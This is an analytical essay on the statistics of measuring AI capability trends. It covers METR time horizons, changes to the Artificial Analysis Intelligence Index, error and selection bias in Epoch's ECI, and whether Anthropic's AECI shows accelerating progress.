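METR's curve can bend even where the suite has plenty of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

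If a model series grew steadily in capability, its time horizon would rise quickly from 2 to 30 minutes, and then progress would appear to slow down. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes and o1 had a horizon of about 40, so most of the progress between them fell in this easy range. If Fithian is right, multiplying the horizon by the same factor after o1 takes a larger gain in capability, and a straight line on METR's chart would hide some acceleration.

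### The changing Artificial Analysis index

Most evaluators respond to saturation by replacing benchmarks. Artificial Analysis does this with its Intelligence Index and publishes the changes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, has nine components.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Tasks × runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Business projects that span several weeks | 15% | 91 × 1 |
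| AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 5% | 657 × 1 |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | 100 × 5 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source code | 15% | 132 × 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Work through a command line | 10% | 66 × 3 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific work through a command line | 15% | 70 × 3 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% | 40 × 5 |
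| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual knowledge and avoiding false answers | 15% | 3,000 × 1 |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% | 1,000 × 1 |

If the benchmarks' errors are independent and equally large, the nine benchmarks with these weights reduce error as much as eight equally weighted ones would. So the weighting reduces precision only slightly, and saturation is probably a bigger threat to precision.

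AA-Briefcase is less exposed to saturation because it is scored with an Elo rating, a relative rating like those used in chess, rather than as a percentage of correct answers. Artificial Analysis calculates the rating from pairwise comparisons of models' work and scores from a checklist, then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 0.25, and each further 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index until the rating reaches 2,500. The company says it may change these reference values as models improve, which would break the series again.

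The number of benchmarks has stayed at nine or ten since September 2025, while the benchmarks themselves have changed almost completely.

| Version | In use | Benchmarks | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September to December 2025 | 10 | Added two tests of agents |
| 4.0 | January to June 2026 | 10 | Replaced MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025 with GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt |
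| 4.1 | June to August 2026 | 9 | Removed IFBench; replaced or upgraded three agent tests |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 10 | Removed GPQA Diamond; added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September to October 2026 | 10 | Added AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of two older tests |
| 5.0 | October to November 2026 | 9 | Removed four benchmarks, added three, and made CritPt harder |

None of the ten benchmarks from January 2026 is still in the index in its original form. Four of them (AA-Omniscience, CritPt, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench) have successors under similar names. Even between versions 4.3.2 and 5.0, the benchmarks that carried over without a new version made up only 35% of the new weight.

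These changes lowered some models' scores more than others. On 7 June, shortly before version 4.1, Claude Opus 4.8 had 61.4 points and MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, had 54.7, according to a copy of the scores in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*. On version 4.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave them 56 and 44. The gap grew from about 7 points to 12 within days. It is unclear from the totals whether the harder tests revealed a difference that easier ones had hidden, or whether MiniMax M3 is weaker at the agent tasks that gained weight.

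GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 points on version 4.1.1, but Astra led by 4 points on version 4.2 and by 6 on version 4.3. Saturation explains part of the change. GPQA Diamond could hardly separate the two models, whereas Astra scored 33.2% and Sol 28.2% on GDP.pdf, well within the range where scores are informative. But that difference adds only half a point to Astra's lead on version 4.2, and its lead of about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 0.6 points under the current conversion. Most of the 4 points must therefore come from other changes, such as the new weights and the regrading of older tests, or from rounding.

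The timing of revisions could also bias an index. When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2, it said it had been working on version 5 for months and had held back updates to keep the index stable through major launches. There is no good reason to doubt this. Still, if evaluators revise their suites more readily when an apparently strong model scores badly than when it scores well, their indices will tend to overstate progress, even if every new benchmark is better than the one it replaces.

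### Linking an old suite to a new one

A chart that joined scores from the different versions would show Astra losing 8 points in a few days. An analyst needs models scored on both the old and new suites to continue a series across the change, and the table uses five. Willison (2026) recorded the earlier scores of GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 in August, and Artificial Analysis published the later scores of all five.

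| Model | Before version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| Mean | 58 | 45 | −13 |

The simplest link adds the average loss of 13 points to every score on the new version. If these five models were a random sample, the link would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. All later models would share this error, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between them, but it would put a false step in the series where the suite changed. Each further revision would add another error, and after four independent links of the same quality, the combined standard error would be about 3 points.

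A constant shift also assumes that a point means the same on both versions, and here it doesn't. The five models are spread about 1.5 times as widely on version 4.3 as before, so a better link adjusts for both the mean and the spread:

old score = 58 + (new score − 45) / 1.5

For models within the range of the five, the two methods mostly agree. Muse Spark 1.3, which scores 48 on version 4.3, would score 61 on the old scale with the first method and 60 with the second. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which scores only 26, would score 39 or 45, depending on the method. The choice of method matters most for models unlike those used to make the link, usually the oldest and newest in a long series.

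No formula can make the old and new suites measure the same thing. The second method converts Astra's 6-point lead over Sol on version 4.3 into a 4-point lead on the old scale, but Astra had no lead on the old suite. An analyst who wants one continuous series has to choose which suite's scores to use for the period when the two overlapped. If the old suite was saturated, the new one measures the gap better, provided it covers the same abilities.

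Saturation makes it harder to link two benchmarks when the models tested on both are too strong for one and too weak for the other, as with the models tested on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME. Suppose the old benchmark has a difficulty of 120, the new one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model at 140 scores 98% on the first and 2% on the second, and each of these scores contains only 7% as much information as a score of 50%. It would take many such models to establish how far apart the two benchmarks are. With a third benchmark of difficulty 140, models at 130 can link it to the old benchmark and models at 150 can link it to the new one. Each score used in these links contains 42% as much information as a score of 50%.

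The ECI's joint fit makes these links automatically, as long as Epoch keeps the old benchmarks that current models have saturated. Removing them would save no money, because the old results already exist, and would make the early part of the series less certain.

A company that recalculates a weighted mean for each version of its index has to retest older models on the new suite, which takes time. Raschka, who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, found Artificial Analysis pages for 87 of the gallery's models. On 2 November 2026, only 15 of those had a total score on version 5.0, so at most 15 models in the gallery could have linked that version to the previous one.

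## How error in the index becomes error in the trend

A faulty link between two versions of an index shifts all later scores together, but each model's score also has its own error. When an analyst fits a line to the record-setting models, these individual errors cause an error in the measured rate of progress. The size of that error depends as much on when the models were released as on how precisely the index scores them.

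### The standard error of a slope

Suppose the models' errors are independent and equally large. The slope of a least-squares line through their scores then has a standard error of

σ / √(sum of (t − t̄)²)

Here σ is the error of one model's score, t is a model's release date in years, and t̄ is the mean release date. Adding benchmarks can reduce σ to the extent that their errors are independent. Only adding models or covering a longer period can increase the denominator.

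An error of 2 points per model is realistic for the ECI. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the 90% intervals of the newest leading models are about 6 points wide, which means a standard error of a little under 2 points. The table assumes evenly spaced release dates.

| Models and period | Slope error if σ is 2 points | Slope error if σ is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 8 models over 2 years | 1.1 points a year | 0.5 |
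| 4 models over 0.6 years | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 25 models over 0.6 years | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 models over 1.2 years | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year across the eight models in the first row and then by 22 points a year across the four in the second. Judging the 2026 claims about Anthropic's models involves a similar comparison between a short recent period and a longer earlier one. In the example, the slope ratio is 22/14, or 1.57. The relative errors of 8% in the early slope and 20% in the late one combine to 22%, which gives the ratio an approximate 95% interval of 0.90 to 2.24. This interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no acceleration.

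Halving the error per model narrows the interval to between 1.24 and 1.91, which excludes 1. That reduction in error takes four times as many benchmarks if their errors are independent, and it may be impossible if they are not.

Waiting can reduce the error in the trend as much as adding benchmarks can. If record-setting models keep arriving at the same pace for another seven months, the late period will contain seven models over 1.2 years, and the error of its slope will fall from 4.5 to 1.9 points a year with no new benchmarks. Evaluators don't control how many record-setting models are released, and matching that precision within the original 0.6 years would take more than 25 of them.

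The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit of extra benchmarks. Some releases improve capability more than others, so models would scatter around a straight line even if the index were perfect. If 1.2 of the 2 points were real scatter, halving the measurement error would reduce σ only to 1.4 points, and the interval for the slope ratio would run from 1.09 to 2.05.

The choice of benchmarks can change the slope too. Ho and colleagues tested this 100 times by randomly dropping some of their benchmarks, refitting the scale and measuring the frontier trend again. The middle 95% of slopes ran from 0.43 to 0.64 capability units a year, or roughly 10 to 15 ECI points. This range is nearly as wide as the 95% interval from the full set of benchmarks, 0.45 to 0.67. Part of the spread may come from changes in the scale's unit, which would cancel out of a slope ratio. But the subsets overlapped,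 so entirely different benchmarks could have produced a wider range.

### The bias of records

A frontier trend includes only models that set a record, and a model is more likely to set one if its score is too high. Suppose five equally capable models come out together, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will exceed their true level by 2.3 points on average. At 14 points a year, that is about two months of progress that hasn't happened. The inflated record stands until another model beats it, so a slightly better model with an accurate score may not appear on the frontier.

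This bias raises the whole line without changing its slope, as long as the error and the number of close rivals stay the same. If the number of close rivals grows from two to ten over two years, the bias grows from 1.1 to 3.1 points and adds about 1 point a year to the measured pace. The bias also grows if the index scores recent models less precisely than older ones, which makes progress look faster than it is. Better precision for recent models has the opposite effect.

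The 90% interval for an ECI score is about 9 points wide for the original GPT-4, 3 points for o3 (April 2025) and 6 points for the newest models. If five equally capable models had competed for each of these records, with fully independent errors, the record score would have been too high by an average of 3.3 points for GPT-4, 1.1 for o3 and 2.3 for the newest models. Steady progress of 14 points a year would then have looked like 13 points a year up to o3 and 15 points a year afterwards, a slope ratio of about 1.16. The real distortion is probably smaller, because GPT-4 had few close rivals in March 2023 and the newest models share some of their error through the two anchor models. Shared error doesn't affect which model scores highest.

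An analyst can avoid selecting lucky scores by fitting the line to all the main releases from a few large developers, including releases that didn't set a record. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes this check for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and its main conclusions stay the same.

### Errors that grow with time

An error that is equal for every model leaves the slope unchanged. If a harsh grader lowers every model's score by 2 points, the trend line is 2 points lower but just as steep. An error that grows with release date adds its own rate of growth to the slope. If contamination adds nothing to the scores of two-year-old models and 3 points to those of today's models, the index overstates progress by 1.5 points a year. Training aimed at the tests has the same effect if developers do more of it each year.

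The standard error of the slope does not reflect an error in the index that grows steadily over time. Such an error moves the points onto a new straight line without increasing their scatter, so the fit can look excellent. Adding benchmarks doesn't help if the new ones have the same problem.

A steadily growing error exaggerates progress but understates its relative acceleration. If the true pace doubles from 8 to 16 points a year and contamination adds 2 points a year throughout, the measured slopes are 10 and 18, a ratio of 1.8 instead of 2. The error creates a false acceleration only if it starts growing, or grows faster, partway through the series.

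Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers optimise their models for particular benchmarks. They took benchmarks released since 2024 and compared nine on which a major developer had published a score with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to about 3 ECI points. Randomly dividing the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result is weak evidence of optimisation. The gap is also an average over models, and it biases a trend only if it grows from one generation to the next. Developers may well have trained on material similar to benchmarks they never mention.

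### The evidence for acceleration in 2024

Epoch AI reported that the pace of progress on the ECI nearly doubled in 2024. The analysis covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which set a record. Epoch fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 dates for it, and kept the date that gave the smallest squared errors.

The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before it and by 15.5 afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch resampled the models, identified the record-setters again and refitted the lines. The 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

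Two lines nearly always fit better than one, so Epoch also used AIC and BIC, two scores that penalise a model for each extra parameter. Two lines scored better on both, and did so again in about 90% (AIC) and 80% (BIC) of resampled sets of record-setters. These comparisons probably favour two lines somewhat too much, because they count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter even though Epoch had picked the best of 5,000 dates. Epoch didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the analysis is better evidence that the pace increased than that it increased suddenly.

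The slope before the breakpoint also depends on poorly measured models. The four record-setters from before 2023 in Epoch AI's published data were all released between December 2021 and March 2022, and their scores have 90% intervals 18 to 33 points wide. Epoch AI advises caution with these early estimates but says leaving them out doesn't substantially change the conclusions.

Ho and colleagues used simulated models and benchmark scores to test how quickly such a method detects real accelerations and how often it finds ones that aren't there. They fitted two lines with an estimated breakpoint and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold. At a moderate noise level, the method detected a true doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. When the simulated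 pace never changed, the method still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

The early detections are therefore less impressive than they look, because a method that often reports an acceleration will also report a real one quickly. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations took almost as long to detect as a doubling, which may mean that noise helped trigger many of the detections. On real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold of 2. They recommend treating such a result as a reason to investigate further.

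### Reasoning models and the date of the break

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. These models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. If they caused the acceleration, a breakpoint in April is five months too early. Epoch's 90% interval for the breakpoint ends in August, which is also before the release.

Epoch's later analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, suggests an explanation. It fits separate lines to 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, without requiring the lines to meet. The reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the others by 6. On the day the first reasoning models were released, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet has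 to represent a sudden jump in September 2024 as an earlier change of slope, so a breakpoint in April is compatible with reasoning models being the cause.

The slope of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out almost a year before any of the other nine non-reasoning models. A model affects the slope more the further its release date is from the mean. If GPT-4's score were 1 point lower, the slope would be 0.4 points a year higher, and the score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Without GPT-4, the slope for non-reasoning models rises to 10.8 points a year, and the slope ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

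Removing GPT-4 doesn't give a better estimate for the whole period, because it also removes a real lull between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, when the record rose by only 0.3 points. But the comparison shows that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024, so starting the earlier period in 2024 instead of 2023 gives a much smaller acceleration.

### Predicting models that the curve has not seen

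In its April 2026 report, Epoch tested for acceleration by checking how well eight curves predicted the scores of later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to a certain date, used it to predict the scores of models from the next six months, then added one more model to the data and repeated the process. This is a more demanding test than comparing how well the curves fit existing data, because a curve that follows noise in the old data tends to predict new data badly.

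Epoch applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual metrics, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

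The test was not entirely blind, because Epoch chose the eight curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in mid-2024 could not have known that these models would need a separate line.

The three positive results also overlap. MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME make up most of the mathematics index, and all three are among the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues combined in the first version of the ECI. METR's tasks are a separate set, but they mostly involve software. Epoch points out that all three metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for correct results. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose results are harder to check.

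That could explain the result on WeirdML V2, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. A real acceleration might also not show up in its results, because they cover only about a year before reasoning models.

### A possible artefact in several measures

Lewis offers another explanation for why the measures agree. From 2024 on, evaluators released many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. What the ECI measures may therefore have gradually changed at the same time as developers changed what they built.

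Suppose models gain 8 points a year in general knowledge and 15 points a year in multi-step reasoning, both before and after 2024. An index with mostly knowledge tests before 2024 and mostly reasoning tests afterward will rise by about 8 points a year and then by about 15, even though progress has not sped up in either skill. Adding more reasoning tests would make the later slope more precise but would not remove the false acceleration.

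Lewis found that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. Steeper slopes alone needn't bend the trend, because the fit accounts for each benchmark's slope. But we would expect steeper slopes if the scale had shifted towards measuring the skills in which new models differ most.

METR's suite could have a similar flaw. It combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and Lewis observes that models' progress speeds up around the time they master the short tasks. A long task may require a model to get many small steps right in a row. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the chance of completing twenty independent steps from 12% to 36%, so scores on long tasks could rise faster even if the underlying improvement were steady. On this account, WeirdML V2 shows no acceleration because it is a single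 benchmark with a fairly gentle slope.

The error would have to be large to explain all of the acceleration in the ECI. If the true pace had stayed at 8.3 points a year after April 2024, the error would have had to grow by about 7 points a year, reaching roughly 12 points by the end of 2025. Twelve points is more than half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and four times the gap that Ho and colleagues found between benchmarks with and without published scores from developers. However, their comparison was about optimisation for known tests, and a general shift towards reasoning could affect both groups of benchmarks.

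The acceleration in the mathematics index is also harder to explain in this way, because that index covers the same subject throughout. Lewis replies that its oldest benchmark, MATH Level 5, has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the newer ones, and that the acceleration looks smaller in this index than on the ECI. This fits his account, but an acceleration within mathematics still counts against the idea that the ECI merely switched subjects.

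In the METR data that Epoch used, the time horizon grew sevenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, and sevenfold again in the 11 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with an interval from about 2 to 20 hours. Steady progress should have looked slower after o1, once models had passed the easy range that Fithian found in METR's tasks.

Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may separate models better, in which case the ECI would be right to show an acceleration. The older ones may also appear to have gentle slopes because most of the models tested are too strong for them. Refitting the ECI on only the earlier or only the later benchmarks would test his explanation more directly. Lewis didn't try this because so little data would remain that noise might hide even a real acceleration.

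## How the choice of benchmarks has changed estimates of acceleration

METR has run a comparison close to the one Lewis left out, though for other reasons. In January 2026, it re-estimated its time horizons on a larger suite of tasks and refitted the trend. Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole series on both suites, but the difference is larger on the new one.

### METR's larger task suite

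METR calculated how long the horizon takes to double on each suite, for models released in the same periods. The table shows METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Models released | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled 2.2 times a year on the old suite and 2.8 times on the new one. On the old suite, the horizon doubled 1.8 times as often since 2024 as it did over the whole series, and on the new suite this ratio is 2.2. The increase from 1.8 to 2.2 may come partly from mixing the two suites, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and the new series uses their old horizons. If those horizons had fallen on the new tasks, as GPT-4's did, the trend over the whole new series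 would be steeper and its ratio smaller.

Before the new suite, METR had already suggested in its original report that progress had sped up to one doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate was based on only six data points, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*.

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered the description or human time estimate of 53 others. It also moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops, and re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

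The smaller set of models explains little of the change. METR lists horizons on both versions for seven models. A line fitted to those seven gives a doubling time of 174 days with the old horizons and 138 days with the new ones, nearly the same proportional change as in METR's own figures.

About three quarters of that steepening comes from lower estimates for two versions of GPT-4. The horizon of the March 2023 version fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of the November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but that of Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model, rose by only 11%. METR doubled the number of long tasks, but the two GPT-4 versions could hardly do any of them. Fithian's finding that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes may help to explain why their estimates fell. If a model does about equally well on 3-minute and 10-minute tasks, a small change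 in its success rate can greatly change the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

METR ran three models on both suites with both kinds of software, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives the models' horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
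| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

With the old tasks and the old software, o3's time horizon was about 10 times GPT-4o's. The ratio rises to 13 with only the software changed, 19 with only the tasks changed, and 24 with both changed. Measured in doublings, the tasks account for roughly three quarters of the increase from 10 to 24, though this is imprecise because the minutes reported for GPT-4o are rounded. METR also concludes that the software had a fairly small effect. This is supported by METR's run of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, in which the model's horizon still fell by 35%.

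On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the Vivaria software than with Inspect. METR takes this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results barely changed across the four combinations of tasks and software, so an evaluator who tested only that model would have concluded that neither mattered.

The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023, 131 days, lies inside the confidence interval of the old estimate, 165 days. METR warns that the interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite come from the old one. If the added tasks were a random draw from the same pool and every task counted equally, the change would be two to three times as large as expected by chance, where the lower figure treats the altered tasks as new.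 METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It still considers the new suite an improvement, and it probably is one, but comparing the two estimates would suggest a speed-up that came from changing the tasks, not from the models.

### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the AECI, a similar measure for the company's own models. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI-driven research that compresses two years of progress into one, so the company uses the AECI to compare how fast its models improve now with how fast they improved before.

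The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. It has several times as many benchmarks as the public ECI. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal scores to the external ones, so Anthropic advises against comparing AECI values with public ECI values.

Mythos Preview's score was imprecise even with hundreds of benchmarks, because most of them were too easy for the model. Anthropic describes the supply of benchmarks at the frontier as a bottleneck.

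To look for acceleration, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models, kept only those that set a company record, and fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the two lines' slopes ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Most of that range can come from the length of the late period. When Anthropic released its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, it gave two numbers that make this easy to check. A line through its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above that line. If the late line simply joins the breakpoint to Mythos Preview, then

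slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × length of the late period in years)

Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview. The last column of the table shows what the ratio would be if Mythos Preview's score were 2 points too high.

| Length of the late period | Slope ratio | With a score 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 1.6 |

The same 5.8 points thus look like either nearly four times the previous pace or less than twice that pace. Neither ratio is wrong, but both depend on a single model, and Anthropic said it didn't know whether later models would continue the trend.

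Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the trend's error. Because it scored below Mythos Preview and only record scores count, the slope ratio stayed the same. The ratio therefore included an unusually high score but not the ordinary one that followed. The jump could still be real. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd infers from prices that Mythos Preview is about five times as large as its predecessor. A smaller model could easily score near the old trend even if the largest models had risen above it.

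### What refitting on random subsets can test

To calculate the error bars in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic refit the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the middle 95% of each model's scores. If a single odd benchmark had lifted Mythos Preview far above the trend, the model's score would have dropped in the roughly one-fifth of refits that left that benchmark out. Refitting also gives an appropriately wide error bar to a model whose score depends on a handful of hard tests.

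The bars are probably too short even for this purpose, because every refit shares most of its benchmarks with the full index. Suppose the benchmarks are equally informative and have independent errors. The scores from random 80% subsets then scatter around the full index by

√(0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5

times the standard error that comes from choosing these benchmarks out of a large population of similar ones. Anthropic describes the bars as plain percentiles of the refits. On these assumptions, they would have to be twice as long to show how much the score might change with a fresh set of benchmarks of the same kind.

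Random subsets also cannot reveal a bias in the whole pool. In a hypothetical pool of 300 benchmarks, 60% test coding, and a model has an ability of 165 in coding and 155 in everything else. The model scores 161 on the full index. In a random 80% of the pool, the share of coding benchmarks is nearly always between 57% and 63%, so the model's refitted scores range only from about 160.7 to 161.3. An evaluator who gave coding 25% of the total weight would score the same model at 157.5. This 3.5-point difference is more than half of the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded its trend.

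Anthropic also removed whole families of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. Removing a whole family is a better test of the benchmark pool, since leaving out every coding benchmark at once changes the mix of subjects. But it can't show how the ratio would change if the index included subjects Anthropic doesn't test.

Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. This can happen if a developer keeps adding tests of the skills it is currently training.

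Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable set could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and concedes that this is also a choice. A company's internal tests presumably reflect its priorities, so if Anthropic shifted its focus towards agentic coding in 2025, the AECI could overstate the slope of the later part of the trend, as Lewis suspects the ECI does.

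### Ahead of Anthropic's trend or the industry's

Todd agreed that Mythos Preview seemed to be ahead of trend on agentic coding, but thought a single data point should barely change the best guess about the trend. He also noted that Anthropic had been behind on the public ECI, so the new model might only have brought the company level with its rivals. In that case, Mythos Preview could be well above the trend line for Anthropic's own models but on the industry's.

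A company's trend line can differ a lot from the industry's over a short period. If the industry's best score rises by 14 points a year, and a company that is 5 points behind catches up in two months, the company gains 7.3 points in that time, about three times its normal pace. The industry's trend doesn't change. The slope ratio is correct for the company, but it will mislead a reader who takes it for the pace of AI in general.

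The choice of benchmarks could produce the same disagreement even if Anthropic were not catching up with its rivals, because the AECI may give agentic coding more weight than the public ECI does. Checking this would mean scoring Anthropic's models on the public benchmarks alone and comparing the results with the company's earlier trend. If the jump disappeared, the internal benchmarks would be responsible. If the jump remained but the model was only level with its rivals, Todd's explanation would be more plausible.

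A larger model can also raise the level of the trend without making it steeper. Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute would bring forward later progress, and that Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at that rate. One data point isn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper trend.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By the autumn, Anthropic had more models and a longer late period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic put it at 1.7. Both figures are far below 4.3, the top of the April range.

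METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

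The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR included more models, not more benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that its figure includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express lists three of these (Models 2, 3 and 4), whose training ended between July and October 2026, as well as one unreleased model from 2022. The increase is small compared with the interval, so the two estimates agree.

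The added models help most by extending the late period, which reduces the error in its slope, but they may add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models, and guessed that each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, the paired scores share much of their error.

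Unreleased models also have no release date. If an analyst dated public models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training, the unreleased ones would appear too early for their scores. If release came two months after training and scores rose about 25 points a year, the unreleased models would be about 4 points too high relative to the others. An error of that size at the end of a one-year period could by itself raise a slope ratio from 1.7 to 1.9, so the analyst needs to date all models by the same rule.

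### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A slope ratio of 1.9 could result from either a gradual speedup in Anthropic's progress or a single jump followed by roughly the same pace as before. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

dprkay tested the idea informally by redrawing METR's chart with different groups of models, among them only the public ones, only the Opus models and only the largest family at each date. The late trend on the original chart rises by 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. When dprkay drew new lines without the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. These are lines drawn by one person on a chart with few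 points, without error bars, so they can't overturn METR's estimate. They do show that about as good a fit is possible with a clearly lower pace after the jump, about 25 points a year instead of 29.

An analyst can allow for both a jump and a new slope, as Epoch AI did by fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. But with about a dozen models from one company, the extra parameter would make the estimate of the new slope even less certain.

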